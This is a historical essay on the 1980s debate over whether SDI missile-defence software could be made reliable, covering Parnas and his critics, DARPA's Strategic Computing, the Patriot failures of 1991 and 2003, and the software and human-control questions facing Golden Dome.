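Charles Seitz, a computer designer at Caltech who had stayed on the panel, put this case against Parnas in a debate at MIT in 1985. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group critical of SDI, organised the debate. Danny Cohen, the panel's chairman, joined Seitz, and Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist and well-known critic of his own field, joined Parnas. Seitz argued that engineers understand hierarchies well, and that a hierarchy suits the physical layout of the satellites and divides the software into modules that can be built and tested separately. When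 Cohen cited the space shuttle as an example of large, complex software that worked, Parnas answered that NASA can postpone a launch up to the last second, but a president cannot ask the Soviet Union to postpone a war.

Bowyer thought Parnas clearly won the exchange, which he summed up as "We can't test it" against "We can build it". That may be fair to Seitz's speech, but it is less fair to the panel's report, which makes testing one of the main reasons for its design. The harder question for the panel is whether tests of the parts show how the whole system would perform. The panel itself admitted that testers would have to rely on simulation for one task, long-distance coordination in midcourse. The defence would gain a lot by using it to work out where warheads were heading, so that no single area had to face too many at the end.

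### Would the parts fail separately?

Richard Lipton, a Princeton computer scientist and former student of Parnas who sat on the Eastport panel, went further than the report. He debated Parnas at Stanford on 19 December 1985. Dave Caulkins, a member of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, wrote the surviving account in the Arms-Discussion Digest (1985) and warned readers that it was incomplete and might be biased.

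According to Caulkins, Lipton agreed with many of Parnas's criticisms and proposed having no central battle-management system. Each satellite would carry its own sensors, weapons and computers and choose its own targets. It could receive advice from other satellites but would not need it. Different companies could write the software, and Lipton joked that the KGB could write some of it. Engineers could test each satellite alone and add new ones at any time. Lipton compared the result to the American banking system, which worked reasonably well although nobody had ever tested it as a whole. Major Simon Worden, the science adviser to SDI's director, said his office was also thinking in terms of independent elements.

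Parnas replied that a fleet of independent satellites is still a system. He thought finding the warheads was so hard that the satellites would have to pool all their data, which would bring back the coordination Lipton wanted to remove. Richard Garwin of the UCS panel, who sided with Parnas, said the Soviet Union could make the warheads even harder to find by making real missiles behave like decoys and putting warheads on a few of the decoys.

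Like the UCS panel, Parnas rejected the assumption that layers of defence fail independently, which he called unproven and probably false. Layers that share a software mistake, for example, could fail together. Suppose that 9,000 warheads face three layers, each of which would stop 90 percent of them by itself. If the layers fail independently, only 9 warheads get through. But if all three use the same mistaken rule for spotting decoys, the same 900 warheads could get past every layer. Engineers who tested each layer alone would measure 90 percent in both cases, so they could not tell from those tests whether to expect 9 warheads or 900.

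Even a much smaller shared flaw would account for most of the warheads that get through. If the flaw lets 1 percent of the warheads through every layer and the layers are otherwise independent, 90 get through because of the flaw and 9 by chance.

The same difficulty applies to Lipton's satellites, because all the companies writing their software would be working from the same American guesses about Soviet decoys. If those guesses were wrong, the satellites could all fail together. His design was still an improvement on a single central program in one respect, since different companies are unlikely to make the same typing error and a program that crashes on one satellite need not crash on the next. The Eastport panel saw part of the danger of shared mistakes. It discussed having several teams write the same program separately and comparing the programs' answers, and it recommended research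 into how often such teams make the same mistakes. This technique would not help if the specification given to every team was wrong.

### Simulation, telephones and deterrence

John McCarthy of Stanford, a founder of artificial intelligence research, thought the critics were passing off a political opinion as computer science. In a draft letter dated 31 July 1985, McCarthy (1985) wrote that they were "speaking beyond their competence". He argued that engineers already wrote programs for emergencies too dangerous to stage, and had ways to make them reliable. They could prove parts of a program correct and simulate battles more complex and stressful than a real attack.

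His main example was the telephone network. He wrote that AT&T's electronic switching program had 50 million lines of code, against an estimate of 6 to 10 million for SDI, and 14,000 interconnections, against 4,500 for SDI. It had worked well from the moment AT&T turned it on, although nobody had tested it in "battle". These figures come from a draft. *Computing for SDI* (1985), a file of notes from a few days earlier, lists the AT&T program at about 10 million lines.

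The telephone example is a good answer to people who said that nobody could write so large a program. Anthony Ralston, another computer scientist, had told the journal *Science* that he saw no prospect of anyone writing 10 million correct lines in the foreseeable future. *Statement on SDI* (1985), a draft in McCarthy's files from early August, quotes him and replies that no principle of computer science sets such a limit. Parnas's argument did not depend on such a limit. The telephone company knew what its customers would do, could watch them do it every day, and could correct the program afterwards. Barry Shein of Boston University, writing in the same digest as Caulkins, said a friend who had worked on the network told him that when 25,000 calls dropped at once, the callers just cursed and redialled.

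Bowyer later compared SDI with a chess program, telephone switching, the space shuttle, a nuclear power plant and a fighter jet. He looked for six complications, including strict deadlines, sensors working in uncontrolled conditions and an opponent trying to fool the system. Only SDI had all six. The fighter jet came closest, but pilots can fly it many times before a war.

Simulation is a stronger reply, because programmers could use it to find many ordinary errors without a war and to test the software against thousands of different attacks. But the programmers who simulate an attack have to decide what the enemy's decoys look like, and they may leave out the same thing that the battle-management programmers left out. McCarthy saw that the programs would have to adapt to uncertainty about enemy weapons. He also noted that the attacker had a software problem, since the devices meant to get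 missiles through the defence would depend on programs that were hard to debug.

McCarthy also wrote in his notes, "Perfection is not required in order to have a deterrent effect." This familiar case for a partial defence lowers the standard that the software has to meet. The Eastport panel likewise did not expect early versions to be nearly perfect, only to make the result of an attack harder to predict. Reginald Adams, an Air Force captain, compared the two sides in a master's thesis, *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates* (1990), and traced part of the quarrel to this difference in standards. He wrote that Parnas held the software to Reagan's promise of making nuclear weapons obsolete, while Cohen counted any progress towards a defence as a major accomplishment.

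Parnas agreed that Soviet planners would have to assume the shield worked. He thought this was bad for the United States, because the Soviets would act on that assumption while Americans could not rely on the shield. The UCS panel had likewise predicted that each side would overrate the other's defence and build more missiles. The software argument alone does not settle whether to build a partial shield, because someone who thinks Soviet doubt would prevent a war can accept all three of Parnas's premises and still want to build one.

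### The 1988 assessment

Congress asked its Office of Technology Assessment whether SDI could meet its software requirements. Parnas, Seitz and Garwin sat on the study's advisory panel. The Office of Technology Assessment's *SDI* (1988) found a "significant probability" that the system would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a real war. The office used "significant" to mean large enough to take seriously, and arbitrarily defined a catastrophic failure as a loss of at least 90 percent of the system's performance. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says 'Star Wars' Wouldn't Work* reported that such a failure was "likely", which is stronger than the finding. The office based its judgement on experience with large programs and did not calculate a probability.

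The office's view was close to Parnas's. It wrote that there might always be unresolvable questions about how dependable the software was and how far to believe any estimate of its dependability. In response to the telephone example, it said the long-distance network had become highly dependable only after extensive use and modification. It found no existing system that could serve as an adequate model for a full-scale defence. American programmers had experience only with defences that attack warheads at the end of their flight, and adding the boost phase and midcourse would make the software much more complex. The office thought the system might not even pass the more realistic tests that engineers could devise in peacetime.

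SDI officials answered that the software problems were manageable and that the armed forces had deployed other systems without complete testing, including the Minuteman missile and the Navy's Aegis ship defence. They also quoted Frederick Brooks, a leading authority on large software projects, who had told a Senate hearing that he saw no reason why engineers could not build the software with existing methods. Brooks was not optimistic about programming in general, and had written in 1987 that no invention was likely to do for software reliability what electronics had done for computer hardware. He and Parnas disagreed about SDI even though both had long practical experience, which shows how little agreement there was among experts.

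*Speaking as scientists*, by the historian Rebecca Slayton, compares the computing dispute with the one among physicists. She found that physicists described the shield in terms of simple systems that obey fundamental laws, which gave them some common ground. Computer professionals talked about complex systems and how people produce them, and they stayed divided between theory and practice. For example, when Jastrow challenged the UCS panel's figure of 2,400 laser satellites, both sides could redo the geometry, and the panel had already conceded the error. But when McCarthy asked for a law of computer science that ruled out reliable SDI software, Parnas had none. He had twenty years of experience with programs that failed under conditions their programmers had not foreseen, but he could not show by calculation that the next program would fail too.

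## What was artificial intelligence expected to solve, and what has it changed?

Two years before Parnas resigned, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, proposed a way to deal with conditions that programmers fail to foresee. In *Strategic Computing* (1983), a plan published seven months after Reagan's speech, DARPA complained that military computers had "inflexible program logic" and could not adapt when an enemy did something unexpected. It wanted to spend about $600 million over five years on machines that could see, understand speech and reason like human experts. It chose three projects to drive the research: an autonomous vehicle, an assistant for pilots, and a system to help the Navy manage the battles of an aircraft-carrier group.

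The plan's main example was a radar from a recent war, designed to follow aircraft through any manoeuvre and ignore decoys. The enemy, who had the same radar, sent in aircraft in groups of four, which split off in four directions as they came over the horizon. The radar jittered around the middle of the group until it had lost all four. The remedy was simple, but nobody at the front could program it. Even working as fast as they could, engineers took several days to recreate the situation at home, write and test new software, and fly it out to the radars.

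DARPA took the episode as a reason to build machines that could adapt by themselves. The episode also supports Parnas's argument. The radar failed because its programmers had not anticipated a tactic, and it could be fixed only because the war lasted long enough. Programmers of a missile defence would have about half an hour to make such a fix.

DARPA called missile defence an "extremely stressing example" of the need for better machines, although it was not one of the three projects. It expected the situation to be complex and unpredictable, with events moving so fast that people would have to place "almost complete reliance" on automated systems. The Defense Science Board, a panel of Pentagon advisers, also listed missile defence among the promising further uses of the new computers, according to *Computing, research, and war*, an article on the military's role in computer science.

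### Early objections

Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, the group that organised the MIT debate, feared that the programme would lead to autonomous weapons. Severo Ornstein, one of its founders, and his co-authors attacked the plan in 1984. Salisbury (2020), in *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI*, quotes their verdict of "ordinary naivete, unwarranted optimism" and the exaggeration common in research proposals. Other observers worried that DARPA had scheduled breakthroughs in advance and that each depended on earlier ones, so one delay could hold up all the work that depended on it. *Strategic computing at DARPA*, an assessment by computer scientists in a leading computing journal, was more favourable and found the plan perhaps overscheduled but "basically sound".

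Jonathan Jacky criticised both Strategic Computing and SDI. In the June 1985 issue of *The Atlantic*, he argued that software would be a serious problem for SDI. In *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, a later introduction to his writings of the period, he says he believes this was the first article in a popular magazine to explain the problem. In a 1987 history of Strategic Computing, he argued that DARPA had once been a benevolent sponsor of general research but had become "militant and politicized", and that the computer scientists who defended the programme were making excuses for it.

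### Why Parnas expected little help

Parnas distinguished two meanings of artificial intelligence, one of which covers any program that solves a problem that used to require human intelligence. He admired some of this work, but each program was specific to its problem, and he found no common method that he could apply to missile defence.

In the other sense, artificial intelligence means programs built from rules of thumb, which researchers collect by studying how human experts solve a problem. DARPA had high hopes for these "expert systems", but Parnas thought the approach dangerous. The rules people give turn out to be inconsistent and incomplete, so programmers add a new rule whenever they find a case the program gets wrong, and the program's behaviour becomes hard to predict. Parnas had read that the standard success story, a program for configuring VAX computers, had become a "maintenance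 nightmare".

An expert system also needs rules collected from people who can already do the task. Parnas asked whether anyone could look at objects coasting through space and reliably tell warheads from decoys. If nobody could, researchers had no rules to collect.

Others hoped that computers would write the software from a description of what it should do. Parnas answered that people had been talking about "automatic programming" since the 1940s, when it meant a machine that punched the right holes in paper tape. Each time, the term had turned out to mean a more convenient programming language. People also make mistakes in descriptions, as they do in programs, and nobody had the information to write a description of the SDI software that they could trust.

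He raised the same objection to formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. The proofs he had seen covered programs "well under 500 lines" long that did neat mathematical tasks, while estimates for SDI ran to millions of lines. He distrusted long proofs that only their authors would read. In twenty years he had seen one attempt to prove that a program would still give the right answer after a hardware failure, and it relied on extremely unrealistic assumptions. He also wrote that even if size were no obstacle, a proof would mean little because the specification might be wrong.

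### What Strategic Computing delivered

DARPA spent just over $1 billion on the programme between 1983 and 1993. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding, reports mixed results. The Navy got two expert systems that did useful planning and analysis. DARPA cancelled both the pilot's assistant, which had yielded some useful components, and the autonomous land vehicle. A related research vehicle, NavLab, later outperformed any autonomous vehicle that had existed in 1983, though it never did what the plan had promised. Speech recognition and language programs met or exceeded their goals. Machine vision and general-purpose expert systems were the greatest disappointments. DART, a logistics program added later, reportedly helped the United States enough in the 1991 Gulf War to repay everything DARPA had spent on AI under the programme.

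These results fit Parnas's objections fairly well. The successes came in tasks such as logistics and speech recognition, where people already knew what a good answer looked like. A missile defence would have had to work in a setting that nobody had seen, and Salisbury writes that researchers could build a system for one carefully defined setting but had great difficulty applying it in another.

Roland and Shiman found no evidence for some critics' suspicion that Strategic Computing was a cover for SDI research. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, distrusted SDI and gave up $400 million to get it out of his agency. Reagan later shielded SDI from budget cuts, which then fell more heavily on programmes such as Strategic Computing. The programme failed to produce the autonomous weapons that Ornstein's group had feared.

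### What AI has overtaken

Parnas wrote in 1985 that he did not expect twenty more years of research to make the software possible. AI has since removed several of his practical objections, including the labour involved. In 1977 he had begun rewriting a single Navy program by better methods, expecting it to take two to four years, and it was still unfinished in 1985. AI agents now write, translate and debug very large programs, often with one engineer supervising work that would once have taken a team years. Modern AI also learns mainly from examples, so his complaint about rules collected from experts no longer applies, although the behaviour of these systems can still be hard to predict.

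Proofs have grown as well. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a computer-checked proof for seL4, an operating system core with about 8,700 lines of code. AI systems can now write long proofs, and a small, trusted program checks each step, so a proof can be reliable even if nobody reads it.

In all these cases, however, someone can say what the software is supposed to do. The designers of seL4 chose how it should behave and wrote that down precisely. When AI agents translate a program into another language, the old program serves as the specification, and its tests show whether the new version behaves the same way. When they write a new program, its users soon find its faults. A program for fighting a nuclear missile attack has no earlier version to copy and no users until the war. AI might write it in weeks and prove that it follows its rules for recognising decoys, but those rules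 could still be wrong.

AI can probably help even with this. Nobody had designed DARPA's radar to handle four aircraft splitting up, but engineers understood well how aircraft fly. If they had let a learning program play the attacker in a simulator and rewarded it whenever the radar lost a track, it might well have found the trick, and they could have fixed the radar before the war. The same method could test millions of missile attacks, including many that no human planner would think of. An adaptive defence could also learn during the battle. If its first shots showed which objects were heavy, it could revise its estimates about the rest.

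Training against a simulated attacker works better for aircraft manoeuvres than for decoys, because the attacker can use only what the simulator contains. How a balloon looks to an infrared sensor depends on its coating and temperature, which an enemy can keep secret or change. Watching the enemy's test flights helps, but the enemy can keep its best decoys out of them. If the defence learns during the battle, the enemy can arrange for the first objects to mislead it, and a program that changes its rules in combat is no longer quite the program that engineers tested. AI also does not make satellites fail independently, since a decoy that fools one can fool every other satellite carrying the same trained model.

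### Two Patriot failures

The US Army's Patriot, a mobile air-defence system, shows how such software fails in practice. On 25 February 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which hit an Army barracks and killed 28 Americans. In *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, traced the failure to the battery's software. The computer counted time in tenths of a second but stored a slightly inaccurate value for a tenth, so its timing error grew the longer it ran. After over 100 hours, the error was about a third of a second, and the radar looked for the Scud more than half a kilometre from where it was.

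The Army had never used the Patriot against Scuds and had not expected it to run for so long without a break. GAO found that two weeks before the attack, Israeli data had shown a loss of accuracy after eight hours. The Army corrected the software, but the new version reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

Formal verification could have caught this mistake only if someone had specified that the clock must stay accurate for 100 hours. Instead, the Army learned of the problem because people were using the system. Although the war lasted six weeks, the fix came too late for Dhahran.

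In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. The two incidents made up 18 percent of the system's engagements, according to the Army Research Laboratory. The Defense Science Board still called the Patriot a "substantial success", MIT Technology Review reported, because it had shot down eight Iraqi missiles and possibly a ninth. But the board found that the Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic". According to SpaceNews, the board also concluded that troops should have had a greater role in choosing targets, and that the systems for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly.

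An Army briefing gave a further reason, reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). The Army had trained Patriot officers for twelve years to concentrate on ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied". *Who Speaks for Science?*, Kanakia's account of a talk by the historian Rebecca Slayton, blames the incidents on software bugs. The official findings put more weight on how the Army had set up the system and trained its operators. Those operators provided little protection because they had lost the habit of checking the system.

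### Golden Dome's software

Golden Dome would have to connect far more sensors and weapons than a Patriot battery does. Its director, General Guetlein, calls the command software a "glue layer" that will join the armed forces' existing control systems, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Czar Charts Two-Year Plan Focused on Command and Control, Interceptors*. In January 2026 he wanted a first version by that summer, with interceptors added in 2027.

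DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reported in August that the programme had held its first two large tests, one in June at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, Guetlein's deputy, said they were meant to validate the software and new links between sensors and weapons, and to be "the biggest that we've ever done". He promised bigger tests over the next year, which depend on funding from Congress. Tests like these can show whether data from a satellite reaches the right weapon in time, but not whether the software would recognise a decoy that its developers have never seen.

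It is also unclear how much outside scrutiny the tests will get. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth decided to shut the Pentagon's independent testing office. *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) cites sources who said the office's plan to oversee Golden Dome's testing helped trigger the decision.

The Pentagon plans to use AI in several parts of the system. Briefing slides for contractors in 2025 included an "AI-Enabled Fire Control Concept", Defense One reported, and officials expected AI to help connect a wider range of radars and missile batteries. Before automating the work of human operators, the Army intends to list what they do at each terminal and what data they would need (Defense News' *Army looks to artificial intelligence to enhance future Golden Dome* (2025)). This resembles the method of the old expert systems, and it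 makes sense for jobs that people already do well. But *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reported in September that the Pentagon also wants AI that can identify threats amid the confusion of a missile attack. Parnas's question about human experts still applies to the hardest part of that task, telling warheads from unfamiliar decoys in space.

Even some supporters think the programme is neglecting its most difficult software. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, argue that the government has bought sensors and is buying interceptors, but has not yet bought the software that assigns interceptors to missiles. They found no contract for the decision rules, a model to rehearse them or a test to prove them. Such work may exist, since much of Golden Dome is secret. In 1985, the Eastport panel similarly found that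 SDI's contractors had treated battle management as an extra.

### What can a person decide in time?

At the Stanford debate in 1985, Parnas said there was probably enough time for a person to make the overall decision whether SDI's weapons should fire, according to Caulkins's notes in the Arms-Discussion Digest. He doubted that anyone could trust what the software would do once it had permission, so his case did not depend on machines starting a battle without it. At the same debate, Lipton suggested that the number of satellites armed and ready to fire could depend on the level of alert.

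Guetlein described a similar arrangement in September 2026, saying that Golden Dome's command system can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and can become more automated as a threat develops. Gopalaswamy and Dant ask who decides that the threat has grown, and what happens if an enemy learns what triggers the change. DARPA reported a related worry in 1983, writing that commanders were particularly concerned about how autonomous systems would behave as peace turned to war and the rules for using force changed quickly.

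The longer a person takes to decide whether to launch, the more interceptors the defense needs. In Lair and colleagues' example of a North Korean missile that burns for 100 seconds, the interceptor has 70 seconds to fly. If a person takes 30 seconds to decide, only 40 remain. The interceptor can then fly only 4/7 as far, and the area it covers shrinks to (4/7)², or about a third. To stop four missiles, the United States would then need roughly 17,000 interceptors instead of 5,600. Against the slower-burning Hwasong-15, the same delay would raise the number by only 28 percent.

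In either case, the person could approve the defence as a whole but not each shot. Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon official, goes further and says that Golden Dome's command system must be fully autonomous (Sherman, 2025, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*). People would then control it mainly by writing the rules in advance. Gopalaswamy and Dant offer Israel's public warning system as a model. A radar detection there can set off a warning within seconds with no person involved, because officials wrote the rules beforehand and rehearsed them against thousands of real launches. Golden Dome will not have thousands of real attacks to learn from, and a false alarm that fires interceptors could do much more harm than one that sends people to shelters.

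Keeping a person involved may not help much if that person has little to do. *Losing the Loop*, from INSS, a research institute at the US National Defense University, argues that risk rises when human engagement weakens, not simply when a system is more autonomous. The Patriot incidents of 2003 support this. An officer with 30 seconds to approve a missile defence would also learn of the attack from the same sensors and software that generated the request to fire. The officer could refuse, but would have almost no time to check whether the attack was real.
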